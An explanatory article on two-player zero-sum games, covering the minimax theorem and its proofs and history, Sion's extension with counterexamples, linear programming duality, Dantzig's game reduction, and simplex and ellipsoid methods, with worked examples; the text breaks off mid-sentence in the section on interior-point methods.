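# Zero-sum stochastic games, linear programming and worst-case robustness

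## Zero-sum games and the terms needed to solve them

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess or a bet between two people, one player gains exactly what the other loses. The theory rests on the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. By this theorem, every such game with finitely many actions has a value, an average result that one player can guarantee and the other can keep from going higher. In October 1947 George Dantzig told von Neumann about his early ideas on linear programming, a method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. According to *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022), von Neumann replied with a lecture on the duality theory of such problems and conjectured that it was equivalent to the minimax theorem. A linear program can solve any zero-sum game written out as a table.

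The same reasoning applies well beyond contests between two people. In a stochastic game, the players meet repeatedly, and their choices and chance move them from one state to another. An engineer who wants a structure to hold under every load in some range is treating nature as an opponent, and a programmer who trains an image classifier on the most damaging distortions of each picture is doing something similar. Each setting raises the questions of whether a computer can find the best strategy exactly and how long that takes. How useful the resulting guarantee is remains a separate question, since a strategy that guards against every opponent may do poorly against the one actually faced.

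### A game in pure actions

In the following game, the row player picks Top or Bottom and the column player simultaneously picks Left or Right. The column player then pays the row player the number in the cell given by their choices. If the number is negative, the row player pays the column player instead.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | −1 |
| Bottom | −2 | 1 |

This table is the payoff matrix. Its rows and columns are the players' pure actions, also known as pure strategies.

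A row player who sticks to one action can guarantee only −1, because Top might yield as little as −1 and Bottom as little as −2. A column player who sticks to one action can limit the loss to 1 at best, because they might lose 3 with Left but lose at most 1 with Right. The lecture notes *Two player zero sum games* use the term "loss ceiling" for this second figure.

If the row player has to commit first and openly, Top is the safer choice, the column player answers Right, and the row player loses 1. If the column player commits first, to Right, the row player answers Bottom and wins 1. The difference of 2 between these outcomes is the advantage of moving second. When both players move simultaneously, no pair of moves is stable, because one player would always gain by switching. The column player's best reply to Top is Right, the row player's best reply to Right is Bottom, the column player's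 best reply to Bottom is Left, and the row player's best reply to Left is Top again.

Some tables have no gap between the guarantee and the ceiling. *Zero-sum games* gives an example with rows (2, −1, −2), (1, 0, 1) and (−2, −1, 2), where the middle row guarantees 0 and the middle column has a ceiling of 0. The 0 in the centre is a saddle point because it is the smallest number in its row and the largest in its column. Neither player gains by moving away from it alone, and it makes no difference who moves first. The guarantee cannot exceed the ceiling in any table, because the row that secures the guarantee crosses the column that secures the ceiling at a number that is at least the guarantee and at most the ceiling.

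### Mixed strategies, value and equilibrium

A player can escape the chase around the 2×2 table by choosing actions at random. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, such as "toss a fair coin, then play Top on heads and Bottom on tails". The expected payoff is the average of the table's entries, each weighted by the probability that the players' choices lead to its cell. If the row player chooses row $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the column player chooses column $j$ with probability $q_j$, the expected payoff is $\sum_{i,j} p_i\,a_{ij}\,q_j$, where $a_{ij}$ is the entry in row $i$ and column $j$.

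A row player who flips a fair coin earns (3 − 2)/2 = 1/2 on average against Left and (−1 + 1)/2 = 0 against Right. A mixed reply only produces a weighted average of these two payoffs, so checking the pure replies is enough. The coin's guaranteed level, meaning its lowest expected payoff against any reply, is therefore 0, which is better than the best guarantee without randomising, −1. The column player can also improve by choosing Left a quarter of the time. They then lose 0 on average against Top and 1/4 against Bottom, which lowers their loss ceiling from 1 to 1/4.

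Two rough guesses have shrunk the gap from 2 to 1/4. The minimax theorem implies that the best mixed strategies close it. In this game, the two figures meet at 1/7, when the row player chooses Top with probability 3/7 and the column player chooses Left with probability 2/7. This is the value of the game, the amount that the maximiser can guarantee to receive on average and that the minimiser can guarantee not to exceed. An optimal strategy is one that secures the value whatever the opponent does. Many texts use the terms "maximin strategy" for the maximiser and "minimax strategy" for the minimiser; *Patience of Matrix Games* (2012) uses "optimal" for both.

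This guarantee applies to the average payoff, so a row player who mixes optimally can still lose 2 in a given round. It also depends on hiding the drawn action from the opponent, who may know the whole distribution in von Stengel's set-up. *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* likewise interprets the theorem to mean that a player who moves first and reveals a mixed strategy suffers no disadvantage. With pure actions, the disadvantage of moving first was 2.

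A best reply is a strategy that earns the most against a particular strategy of the opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In a zero-sum game, Nash equilibria are the same as pairs of optimal strategies. *A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from the Assignment Problem* (2024) points out that two optimal strategies are always best replies to each other, and *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) treats "mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium" and "saddle point" as two names for one solution. In other games, an equilibrium strategy is a best reply as long as the opponent also keeps to the equilibrium, but it does not necessarily protect a player against an opponent who departs from it.

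An optimal strategy can differ from the best reply to a known opponent. Suppose the row player learns that the column player chooses by tossing a fair coin. Top then earns an average of (3 − 1)/2 = 1 per round and Bottom earns −1/2, so the best reply is to play Top every time. The optimal mixture earns only 1/7 per round, which is 6/7 less. But a row player who always chooses Top is relying on a forecast, and a column player who notices can switch to Right and gain 1 each round. The optimal mixture requires no forecast, because it earns the same average against Left and Right. Whether that security is worth giving up 6/7 per round depends on how much the row player trusts the forecast, which the payoff matrix can't determine.

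### Linear programs and their duals

A linear program is the problem of maximising or minimising a linear function under linear equalities and inequalities. Imagine a workshop that makes x tables and y shelves. A table earns 3 and a shelf earns 2. Each takes one hour at the saw; a table then needs two hours of painting and a shelf one. With 4 saw hours and 6 painting hours to spend, the owner wants to

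- maximise 3x + 2y
- subject to x + y ≤ 4 and 2x + y ≤ 6, with x and y at least 0.

Two tables and two shelves use up all the hours and earn 10. The owner can show that no other plan earns more without having to try any, because adding the two constraints gives 3x + 2y ≤ 10, and the left-hand side equals the earnings.

The dual is a second linear program that finds the best argument of this kind. It assigns nonnegative weights u to the saw constraint and w to the painting constraint. If the weighted sum of the constraints has a coefficient of at least 3 for tables (u + 2w ≥ 3) and at least 2 for shelves (u + w ≥ 2), then no plan can earn more than 4u + 6w. The dual minimizes this bound. The weights u = 0 and w = 2 give a valid but loose bound of 12, while u = w = 1 gives 10.

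Weak duality means that every admissible pair of weights gives a bound on the value of every admissible plan. Strong duality, which is harder to prove, means that the best plan's value equals the best bound whenever both programs have admissible solutions. In this example, both are 10. A plan and a set of weights with matching values prove that the plan is optimal, and anyone can check this with simple arithmetic.

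For a payoff matrix, von Stengel writes the row player's search for the highest guaranteed payoff as a linear program, and the column player's search for the lowest ceiling on that payoff as its dual. The highest guarantee equals the lowest ceiling because the two programs are dual.

### Polynomial and strongly polynomial time

An algorithm is usually considered fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time stays below some polynomial in the length of the input in bits. Leonid Khachiyan showed that his ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time. *Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games* (2017) uses his result to show that the value of a matrix game can also be computed in polynomial time.

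The "length of the input" depends on how the game is described. A matrix game is given as a full table. In a Boolean game, each player sets a number of true-or-false variables and logical formulas determine who wins, so a description of a few lines can stand for a table with exponentially many rows. For these games, the same work gives only an exponential-time bound. An algorithm that runs in polynomial time in the size of the table helps little when the table is too large to write down.

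A second catch, which Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, is that Khachiyan's bound depends on the number of bits in the data as well as on the number of variables and constraints. Longer numbers in the table unavoidably slow each arithmetic operation, but with the ellipsoid method they also increase the number of operations. By contrast, schoolbook elimination for n linear equations in n unknowns takes roughly n³ operations whether the coefficients have three digits or three hundred.

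*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) defines strongly polynomial time by two conditions, given here in general terms. First, the number of operations must be at most polynomial in the size of the problem alone, regardless of how many digits the numbers have. Second, when the inputs are fractions, the length of every intermediate number must be at most polynomial in the length of the whole input. Without the second condition, an algorithm could hide a huge amount of work in a few operations. Squaring a number doubles its length, so fifty successive squarings count as only fifty operations but produce a number about 10^15 times as long as the first.

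Nimrod Megiddo introduced the notion of a strongly polynomial algorithm in 1983, calling it "genuinely polynomial", and gave such an algorithm for finding feasible solutions when each inequality contains at most two variables. In 1985, Éva Tardos gave one for sending flows through a network at minimum cost, and she later extended her approach to a broader class of "combinatorial" linear programs. The general case remained open for decades, and *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026) still listed it as an outstanding open question in October 2026. OpenAI settled it on 24 November 2026 with a strongly polynomial algorithm for all linear programs. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists this result next to another recent advance, a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic zero-sum games with perfect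 information, in which only one player chooses in each state.

### Decisions over time

In a Markov decision process, a single player moves through a set of states. In each state the player picks an action, which earns a reward and determines the probability of moving to each possible next state. Lu and colleagues obtain this as the special case of their two-player games in which one player has no state where they choose an action.

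Since play may go on forever, the rewards could add up to infinity. The most common remedy is to number the rounds from 0 and multiply the reward in round t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … are then worth r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … in total, and a steady reward of 1 per round is worth 1/(1 − γ). One can read γ as patience, or as the probability that the game continues for another round.

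Suppose a machine earns 6 a day when run gently and 10 a day when run hard, but each day of hard use ends with a probability of 1/2 that it breaks for good. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, gentle use is worth 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60 and hard use is worth 10/(1 − 0.45), or about 18. With γ = 0.5, the values are 12 and about 13.3, so hard use becomes the better choice.

The choice changes at γ = 4/7, although the machine is the same. If a second player with opposite interests also influences the rewards and the chance of a breakdown, the problem becomes a stochastic game.

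### Payoffs and losses

Game theorists usually let the first player maximise a payoff. In machine learning the learner minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly a model does, and the adversary tries to make it large. Some work on games follows the second habit too: in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games*, the row player is the one who pays. A loss is a payoff with its sign reversed, so translation is mechanical. If $P(p,q)$ is the first player's expected payoff and $L = -P$ the corresponding loss, then

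$$\max_p \min_q P(p,q) = -\min_p \max_q L(p,q).$$

Rewriting payoffs as losses leaves the strategies unchanged, but a lower bound on the payoff becomes an upper bound on the loss, and the worst case becomes the largest number instead of the smallest. From here on, a payoff matrix shows what the column player pays the row player, and the row player maximises. When a designer or learner minimises a cost or loss, they are the column player, and nature or the adversary is the row player.

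## The minimax theorem and the conditions it needs

Von Neumann's theorem concerns who has to commit first. The most the row player can secure by announcing a mixed strategy p and facing the most damaging reply is the max-min. If the column player announces a mixed strategy q first, the lowest average they can hold the row player to is the min-max. Holzman (2025), in *The Minimax Property in Infinite Two-Person Win-Lose Games*, explains the theorem through these two scenarios, which lead to the same expected payoff. If A is the payoff matrix and $p^{\top}Aq$ the expected payoff, every finite game satisfies

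$$\max_p \min_q\, p^{\top}Aq \;=\; v \;=\; \min_q \max_p\, p^{\top}Aq ,$$

where v is the value.

### Solving a small game and checking the answer

In the game with rows (3, −1) and (−2, 1), a row player who chooses Top with probability p has an expected payoff of 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 against Left and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p against Right. The first payoff rises with p and the second falls, so the lower of the two is greatest where they meet, at p = 3/7. A column player who chooses Left with probability q has an expected loss of 4q − 1 against Top and 1 − 3q against Bottom. These meet at q = 2/7.

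The two guarantees are easy to check:

- The row mixture (3/7, 4/7) earns 9/7 − 8/7 = 1/7 against Left and −3/7 + 4/7 = 1/7 against Right.
- The column mixture (2/7, 5/7) pays 6/7 − 5/7 = 1/7 to Top and −4/7 + 5/7 = 1/7 to Bottom.

The row player can therefore guarantee an average payoff of at least 1/7, and the column player can keep the average loss to at most 1/7. These two mixed strategies prove that the value of the game is 1/7 without the minimax theorem, which establishes that every finite zero-sum game has such a pair.

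Equalising the payoffs works here because no cell is a saddle point. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, give a table with rows (2, 3) and (1, 0), where the 2 is a saddle point. A row player who equalised the payoffs in that table would play each row half the time and earn 3/2, but always playing the first row guarantees 2.

### The proof

One half of the theorem is easy. For any mixed strategies p and q,

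$$\min_{q'}\, p^{\top}Aq' \;\le\; p^{\top}Aq \;\le\; \max_{p'}\, p'^{\top}Aq .$$

The left end depends only on p and the right end only on q, so the inequality still holds for the p that makes the left end largest and the q that makes the right end smallest. The max-min therefore never exceeds the min-max. This argument works for any payoff function.

The other half takes more work. Karlin and Peres suppose there is a gap between the two sides, choose a number λ strictly inside it, and derive a contradiction.

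1. Subtract λ from every entry of A and call the result Â. All expected payoffs fall by λ, so the max-min is now negative and the min-max positive.
2. For each column strategy q, list what each row earns against it. The list Âq is a point in a space with one coordinate per row. Let K be the set of all these points, together with every point that one can reach from them by raising coordinates. K is closed. It is also convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, because mixing two column strategies averages their lists.
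3. The origin lies outside K. Otherwise some q would hold every row to 0 or less, and the min-max could not be positive.
4. Let z be the point of K nearest to the origin. A small step from z towards another point w of K never leads closer to the origin, which forces z·w ≥ z·z > 0. A hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) at right angles to z therefore separates K from the origin.
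5. No coordinate of z is negative. K allows any coordinate to grow without limit, and with a negative coordinate in z this growth would eventually push z·w below zero.
6. Divide z by the sum of its coordinates. The result is a probability distribution over the rows, and by step 4 it earns more than some fixed positive amount against every q. But the max-min was negative, which is a contradiction.

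In the 2×2 game, the hyperplane also gives the row player's optimal mixture. With λ = 0, which is below the value, steps 2 to 6 go through without a contradiction. Right gives the point (−1, 1) and Left gives (3, −2). The segment between them lies on the line 3s + 4t = 1, whose nearest point to the origin is (3/25, 4/25). Dividing both coordinates by their sum, 7/25, gives the optimal mixture (3/7, 4/7).

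Step 2 relies on mixing. With λ = 1/2 and only pure columns, K would be two overlapping quadrants with corners at (−3/2, 1/2) and (5/2, −5/2). The origin would lie in the notch between them, and no straight line could separate it from K.

The minimax theorem also follows from the strong duality of linear programs, and from learning rules whose average regret shrinks to zero over many rounds. *Von Neumann's minimax theorem through Fourier-Motzkin elimination* (Voorneveld, 2024) gives a short proof that removes variables from a system of linear inequalities one at a time, a method Fourier described in 1826.

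### From Borel's doubts to the 1944 proof

The French mathematician Émile Borel worked with mixed strategies some years before von Neumann, and he doubted that they would always be enough. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) traces how his view changed. Borel asked whether a player in a symmetric game, where both players have the same options and neither has an edge, can always find a mixture that breaks even against every opposing strategy. In 1921 he found one for games with three actions and expected none for larger games. By 1923 he had found one for five actions and thought that seven would probably work too, but not larger numbers. In 1926 he left the question open.

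Von Neumann presented his work in Göttingen in December of that year and published it in 1928. He said that he had learned of Borel's notes only while correcting the proofs, and Kjeldsen finds the dates consistent with this. Historians and textbooks disagree about whether his argument used a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a certain kind of map leaves some point where it is. Karlin and Peres write that it did. Kjeldsen goes through the 1928 paper step by step and finds no mention of fixed points, although a later reader can extract one from the argument. Von Neumann used fixed points explicitly in his 1937 paper on an expanding economy, where he remarked that the economic problem was "oddly connected" with the theory of games.

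Jean Ville gave the first algebraic proof in 1938, in a volume of Borel's treatise on probability. Borel's chapter on games in the same volume does not mention the theorem. The economist Oskar Morgenstern came across Ville's proof by chance in a library while he and von Neumann were writing *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, and they adopted a similar approach. Their 1944 proof, like the one above, uses a hyperplane to separate a point from a convex set. According to *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, their book brought the theorem to wide attention.

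In 1953 Maurice Fréchet argued that Borel deserved the credit for founding game theory and that von Neumann had "simply entered an open door", since older theorems on linear inequalities already implied the minimax theorem. Fréchet was right about the logic, since von Stengel shows that the minimax theorem and Paul Gordan's 1873 theorem on linear equations can each be used to prove the other. But von Neumann replied that from 1921 to 1938 nobody had noticed the connection, and Kjeldsen's reading of the papers largely supports him.

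### Sion's extension

Many decisions have a continuum of options, such as the thickness of a beam, and no table can list them. In 1958 Maurice Sion published a version of the theorem that covers a large class of such problems. Let the minimiser choose x from a set X and the maximiser choose y from a set Y, with payoff f(x, y). Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, requires the following:

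- X and Y are convex, and at least one of them is compact. For sets in ordinary space, compact means closed and bounded.
- f is quasi-concave in y: for every x and every number c, the y with f(x, y) ≥ c form a convex set. Likewise f is quasi-convex in x: for every y and c, the x with f(x, y) ≤ c form a convex set.
- f is upper semicontinuous in y and lower semicontinuous in x. The maximiser's payoff may jump up at a point but never down as y closes in on it, and the reverse holds for the minimiser.

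Under these conditions the max-min equals the min-max, with "supremum" and "infimum" in place of "maximum" and "minimum" because a best choice may not exist. A player may be able to get as close to the value as they like without reaching it.

Quasi-concavity is a weaker condition than concavity. A bell curve is quasi-concave but not concave, because it curves upward in its tails. Von Neumann's 1928 theorem already allowed such functions, as Kjeldsen points out, but it required full continuity and strategy sets of a particular shape. Sion could not reuse the older arguments because fixed-point theorems need continuity and the hyperplane argument needs a form of convexity that quasi-convex functions may lack. He instead used a theorem about how closed sets cover a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent).

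### Games that break each condition

**Convex sets.** If the players of the 2×2 game can use only pure actions, the max-min is −1 and the min-max is 1. Each player's set is then two isolated points, which is compact but not convex. The lecture notes *Zero-sum games* state von Neumann's theorem for compact sets and bilinear payoffs without mentioning convexity, so this game is a counterexample to the theorem as stated there.

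**Quasi-concavity.** Let the minimiser choose x and the maximiser choose y, both between 0 and 1, with payoff (x − y)². If the minimiser commits first, the best choice is x = 1/2, and the maximiser answers with 0 or 1 and gets 1/4. If the maximiser commits first, the minimiser copies the number and the payoff is 0. The two payoffs differ, even though the sets are convex and compact and the payoff is continuous, because the payoff is not quasi-concave in y. When x = 1/2, the payoff is at least 1/4 only at y = 0 and y = 1, and these two points do not form a convex set.

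A coin closes the gap. If the maximiser plays 0 or 1 with equal chance, the expected payoff is

$$\tfrac12 x^2 + \tfrac12 (1-x)^2 = \left(x-\tfrac12\right)^2 + \tfrac14 ,$$

which is at least 1/4 whatever x is. The minimiser has no need to randomise, since x = 1/2 already caps the payoff at 1/4. Karlin and Peres state the general pattern as an exercise: when a continuous payoff is convex in each player's number, the maximiser has an optimal strategy that mixes at most two points, and the minimiser has a pure one.

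Randomising helps because probability distributions form a convex set and the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities, so it is both quasi-concave and quasi-convex. If the strategy sets are compact and the payoff is continuous, the game always has a value in mixed strategies. Karlin and Peres prove this for the unit square by cutting it into small cells, treating the payoff as constant on each, and applying the finite theorem to the resulting table. Making the cells smaller makes the error as small as one likes.

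**Semicontinuity.** In Sion's counterexample, each player picks a number from 0 to 1. The minimiser's correct answer is 0 if the maximiser's number is below 1/2, and 1 otherwise. The payoff is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for any other. A minimiser who moves second can always answer correctly, so the max-min is 0. If the minimiser moves first, the maximiser can always pick a number that makes the answer wrong, so the min-max is 1. Every condition holds except upper semicontinuity in the maximiser's number, which fails because the payoff against the answer 1 drops from 1 to 0 when that number reaches 1/2.

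Mixed strategies give this game a value too, 1/2, because it amounts to guessing a coin flip. But they don't give a value to every game whose payoff jumps. In an exercise by Karlin and Peres, each player names a number from 0 to 1 and the higher number wins 1 from the lower, except that a player who names exactly 1 loses to anything lower. Whatever mixed strategy one player announces, the other can choose a number below 1 that wins with probability as close to 1 as they like. So the row player can't guarantee an expected payoff above −1, and the column player can't hold it below 1.

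**Compactness.** In the larger-integer game, each player names a positive integer and the larger one wins. Holzman gives ties to player 1 and counts a win for player 1 as 1 and a loss as 0. Suppose player 1 announces a probability distribution over the integers. For any small ε, there is an integer so large that player 1 names a smaller one with probability above 1 − ε. If player 2 names that integer, player 1 wins with probability below ε, so the max-min is 0. Reversing the roles gives a min-max of 1, the largest gap possible. The players already use mixed strategies, the payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, and the set of distributions is convex. However, the set is not compact, because probability can shift to ever larger integers without the distributions approaching a limit.

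Compactness on one side is enough, as Sion's theorem states. If player 1 may name only numbers up to 100, player 2 can win by naming 101, so the value is 0. If player 1 may also name "infinity", player 1 wins every time, so the value is 1.

Holzman proves that a win-lose game has a value, and still has one after any deletion of pure actions, exactly when no deletion leaves a copy of the larger-integer game. Steve Hanneke, Roi Livni and Shay Moran had shown the same under an extra limit on the game's complexity. A game that contains a copy can still have a value, but only because of its other actions, such as the "infinity" option.

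### What carries over to other games

Players in a two-player zero-sum game may have several optimal strategies, but they need not coordinate on which ones to use. Let p be any optimal strategy for the row player and q any optimal strategy for the column player. Since p guarantees the row player a payoff of at least v, the value of the game, and q limits that payoff to at most v, the payoff is exactly v.

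Announcing an optimal mixture costs nothing either, since its guarantee already allows for the worst reply.

Both properties depend on one player's gain being the other's loss. In the next game, each cell gives the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Top with Left and Bottom with Right are both Nash equilibria, but if the row player plays Top from the first and the column player plays Right from the second, both get 0. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which the row player chooses Top with probability 2/3, the column player chooses Left with probability 1/3, and each earns 2/3 on average. If the row player announces this mixture, the column player earns 2/3 on average from either column and has no reason to avoid Right, which would cut the row player's average to 1/3. If the row player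 instead announces Top, the column player's best reply is Left, and the row player gets 2. The earlier argument fails here because limiting the column player's losses does not limit the row player's gains.

The minimax theorem can fail with more than two players, even when the payoffs sum to zero. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who has no choices and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs, so the failures above also occur with three players.

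The theorem can also fail when two players face a third. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and player 1 pays the others 1/2 each if all three match. If player 1 announces a mixture first, both opponents can show the likelier side, so the lowest average loss player 1 can guarantee is 1/2. If the opponents commit first and toss separate coins, the highest average loss they can guarantee for player 1 is 1/4, with two fair coins. Player 1's max-min payoff is therefore −1/2, and the min-max is −1/4. The hyperplane proof fails at the convexity step because the midpoint between "both heads" and "both tails" requires a shared coin, which players who randomise independently don't have. With a shared coin, the opponents would act as a single player and the value would be −1/2.

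### Is an optimal strategy too defensive?

Kjeldsen reports a longstanding criticism that the minimax solution is too defensive because it gives the best result only for the worst case. Borel wrote several times about the advantage of being the better psychologist, but an optimal strategy makes no use of psychology.

Two examples support the critics. In the 2×2 game, the optimal row mixture earns 1/7 whatever the opponent does. In larger games, the optimal mixture can earn somewhat more when the opponent makes a mistake. *Zero-sum games* solves a game with rows (2, 5, −1) and (0, −2, 5), where the row player mixes the rows with probabilities 5/8 and 3/8 and the value is 5/4. A column player who mistakenly chooses the middle column loses 19/8 on average, nearly twice the value. But a row player who expected that mistake would play the first row and earn 5.

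The usual reply is that a player who exploits an opponent becomes exploitable. In the 2×2 game, if the row player is right to expect a fair coin, playing Top every time gains the 6/7 mentioned earlier, but it also lowers the guarantee by 8/7, from 1/7 to −1. If either the forecast is correct or the opponent has seen the change and plays Right, Top has a higher expected payoff than the optimal mixture only when the row player's confidence in the forecast is above 4/7.

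This reply is strong against an opponent who can watch and adapt. Both players may believe they are the better psychologist, though at most one of them is right. Kjeldsen, answering a historian who traced Borel's doubts to his interest in psychology, notes that being the better psychologist gives no advantage against an optimal mixture. The reply is much weaker against an opponent whose habits are fixed and recorded, because the record can justify confidence well above 4/7. It is weakest when the opponent is nature, which does not gain from the player's losses.

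## Solving a payoff matrix by linear programming

The row player wants the mixture whose worst case is best, which puts a minimum inside a maximum. This is not yet a linear program, because the most damaging column changes with the mixture. Wayne (2007), in *Linear Programming Lecture III*, gets rid of the inner minimum as follows. Only the pure replies need checking, so the guarantee of a mixture p is the smallest of n numbers, one for each column. A number v is no larger than the smallest of them exactly when it is no larger than any of them. The row player can therefore treat v as one more variable and push it up as far as the columns allow:

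$$\text{maximise } v \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i a_{ij}\,p_i \ge v \ \text{ for every column } j,\qquad \sum_i p_i = 1,\qquad p_i \ge 0 .$$

The column player looks for the lowest ceiling t on the average loss:

$$\text{minimise } t \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j a_{ij}\,q_j \le t \ \text{ for every row } i,\qquad \sum_j q_j = 1,\qquad q_j \ge 0 .$$

Both programs are about as large as the payoff matrix, with one variable for each of the player's actions and one constraint for each of the opponent's, plus a few extras.

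### Why the two programs are dual

As in the workshop example, the dual comes from adding up constraints with weights. Give column j's constraint a weight $q_j \ge 0$, and give the equation $\sum_i p_i = 1$ a weight t, which may have either sign because an equation holds in both directions. The sum is

$$v\sum_j q_j \;+\; \sum_i p_i\Big(t-\sum_j a_{ij}q_j\Big)\;\le\; t .$$

If the weights $q_j$ add up to 1 and none of the brackets is negative, the left side is at least v, so t is an upper bound on what the row player can guarantee. These two conditions are the constraints of the column player's program, and its optimum is the lowest such bound. The weights that prove a bound are therefore a mixed strategy for the column player.

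Both programs are feasible, since any mixture is admissible with v set to the smallest entry of the table in one program and t set to the largest in the other. By strong duality, their optimal values are equal, which is the minimax theorem. The hard part of this proof is strong duality itself, which is usually proved using separating hyperplanes or elimination, much like the direct proofs of the minimax theorem.

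Duality also lets us identify actions a player can ignore. If some optimal row mixture has an expected payoff above the game's value against a column, no optimal column mixture uses that column. This is why the middle column was a mistake in the game with rows (2, 5, −1) and (0, −2, 5).

### Rock-paper-scissors with a stronger rock

Suppose that a win with rock pays 2 and every other win pays 1.

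| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −2 | 1 | 0 |

Write r, p and s for the row player's probabilities of rock, paper and scissors. The program is to maximise v subject to

- p − 2s ≥ v (against rock),
- s − r ≥ v (against paper),
- 2r − p ≥ v (against scissors),

with r + p + s = 1 and no negative probabilities. The mixture (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) makes all three left-hand sides 0, so it guarantees 0. To prove that nothing does better, take the first constraint with weight 1/4, the second with 1/2 and the third with 1/4. Every variable on the left cancels, which leaves 0 ≥ v. The weights are the dual solution, and here they equal the row player's own mixture because the game is the same from both sides of the table.

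The constraints also show that the mixture is unique. With v = 0 they become p ≥ 2s, s ≥ r and 2r ≥ p. Together these give p ≥ 2s ≥ 2r ≥ p, so all three must hold with equality.

Raising the payoff for winning with rock makes the players use rock less. In the ordinary game, where every win pays 1, each action has probability 1/3. If a win with rock pays k instead, the same chain gives rock and scissors probability 1/(k + 2) each and paper k/(k + 2), so for large k both players choose paper most of the time. When k = 2, a row player who still chose each action with probability 1/3 would lose an average of 1/3 per round to an opponent who always chose rock.

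### Turning a linear program into a game

Dantzig showed in 1951 that one can also go the other way. Take the program of maximising c·x subject to Mx ≤ b and x ≥ 0. Its dual is to minimise b·y subject to $M^{\top}y \ge c$ and y ≥ 0. Dantzig built a game from the same data in which each player has one action per constraint, one per variable and one extra:

$$D=\begin{pmatrix}0 & M & -b\\ -M^{\top} & 0 & c\\ b^{\top} & -c^{\top} & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

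Swapping the players only reverses the signs, so neither has an edge and the value is 0. Let (y, x, s) be an optimal mixture, with s the probability of the extra action. No column may pay the row player less than 0, which means

$$Mx \le s\,b,\qquad M^{\top}y \ge s\,c,\qquad b\cdot y \le c\cdot x .$$

If s is positive, dividing the conditions by s shows that x/s is feasible in the original program and y/s is feasible in the dual. By weak duality, the dual objective at y/s is at least the original objective at x/s. The third condition implies that it is also at most that value, so the two are equal and both solutions are optimal.

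The game with the stronger rock is an example. For the program "maximise x subject to x ≤ 2", Dantzig's matrix has rows (0, 1, −2), (−1, 0, 1) and (2, −1, 0). This is the table above, where scissors corresponds to the constraint, paper to the variable and rock to the extra action. Dividing the probability of paper by that of rock gives x = (1/2)/(1/4) = 2, the optimum.

Dantzig noted that the construction can fail when s = 0. For example, maximising x₁ − x₂ subject to x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 gives an optimum of 1. In the corresponding game, choosing the two variables' actions with probability 1/2 each is an optimal strategy, but s is then 0, so we cannot divide by it. Adding the constraint x₁ − x₂ ≥ 2 makes the program infeasible, yet the same mixture is still optimal in the new game. Finding this mixture therefore does not show whether the program has a solution.

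The gap also affected textbook proofs that used Dantzig's game to derive strong duality from the minimax theorem. Ilan Adler repaired the reduction in 2013. Von Stengel later gave a more direct proof and enlarged Dantzig's game so that every optimal strategy either yields an optimal solution of the program or shows that there is none. Benjamin Brooks and Philip Reny constructed another game with this property in 2023 and gave a short elementary proof. These results confirm von Neumann's 1947 conjecture that the minimax theorem and strong duality are equivalent, and that a general method for solving matrix games can also solve linear programs.

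### Simplex, ellipsoid and interior-point methods

The feasible solutions of a linear program form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. If the program has an optimum and the polyhedron has corners, some corner is optimal. Dantzig's simplex method moves from corner to corner along edges that improve the objective. In the 2×2 game with rows (3, −1) and (−2, 1), the region has corners at p = 0, p = 3/7 and p = 1, where p is the probability of Top. If the method starts at p = 1 ("always Top"), where the guarantee is −1, it moves along one edge to p = 3/7, where the guarantee is 1/7. It stops there because the next edge lowers the guarantee, which reaches −2 at p = 0.

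Dantzig developed the simplex method for the US Air Force, and it remains one of the most widely used tools for logistics, according to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025). Huiberts told the magazine that "nobody's seen it not be fast". However, Kukharenko (2025) notes that for every known version of the method, there are instances on which its path has exponentially many edges. Theorists built these instances artificially, and they are compatible with the method's record in practice, but they show that fast runs on past games don't guarantee a fast run on the next one.

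Khachiyan's ellipsoid method of 1979 has the guarantee that simplex lacks. It searches for a point of a region P, which for an optimisation problem consists of the pairs of primal and dual solutions with matching values. Wayne describes the loop:

1. Start with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, large enough to contain P.
2. Test its centre. If the centre lies in P, stop.
3. Otherwise find a constraint that the centre violates. P lies entirely in the half of the ellipsoid on the other side of a plane through the centre.
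4. Enclose that half in the smallest possible new ellipsoid and go back to step 2.

In n dimensions, each round multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at most $e^{-1/(2n+2)}$. When n = 100 that guarantees a reduction of only about half a per cent, but the reductions compound. Once the constraints are slightly loosened, P is either empty or has at least a minimum volume set by the number of bits L in the input, so a polynomial number of rounds is enough to determine whether it is empty. The total is on the order of mn³L arithmetic operations for m constraints. Wayne's slides call this "a theoretical result" and tell readers not to implement it.

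Interior-point methods, which Narendra Karmarkar introduced in 1984, are fast both on paper and in practice. They travel through the inside of the region. For a program that minimises c·x, they add a penalty and minimise

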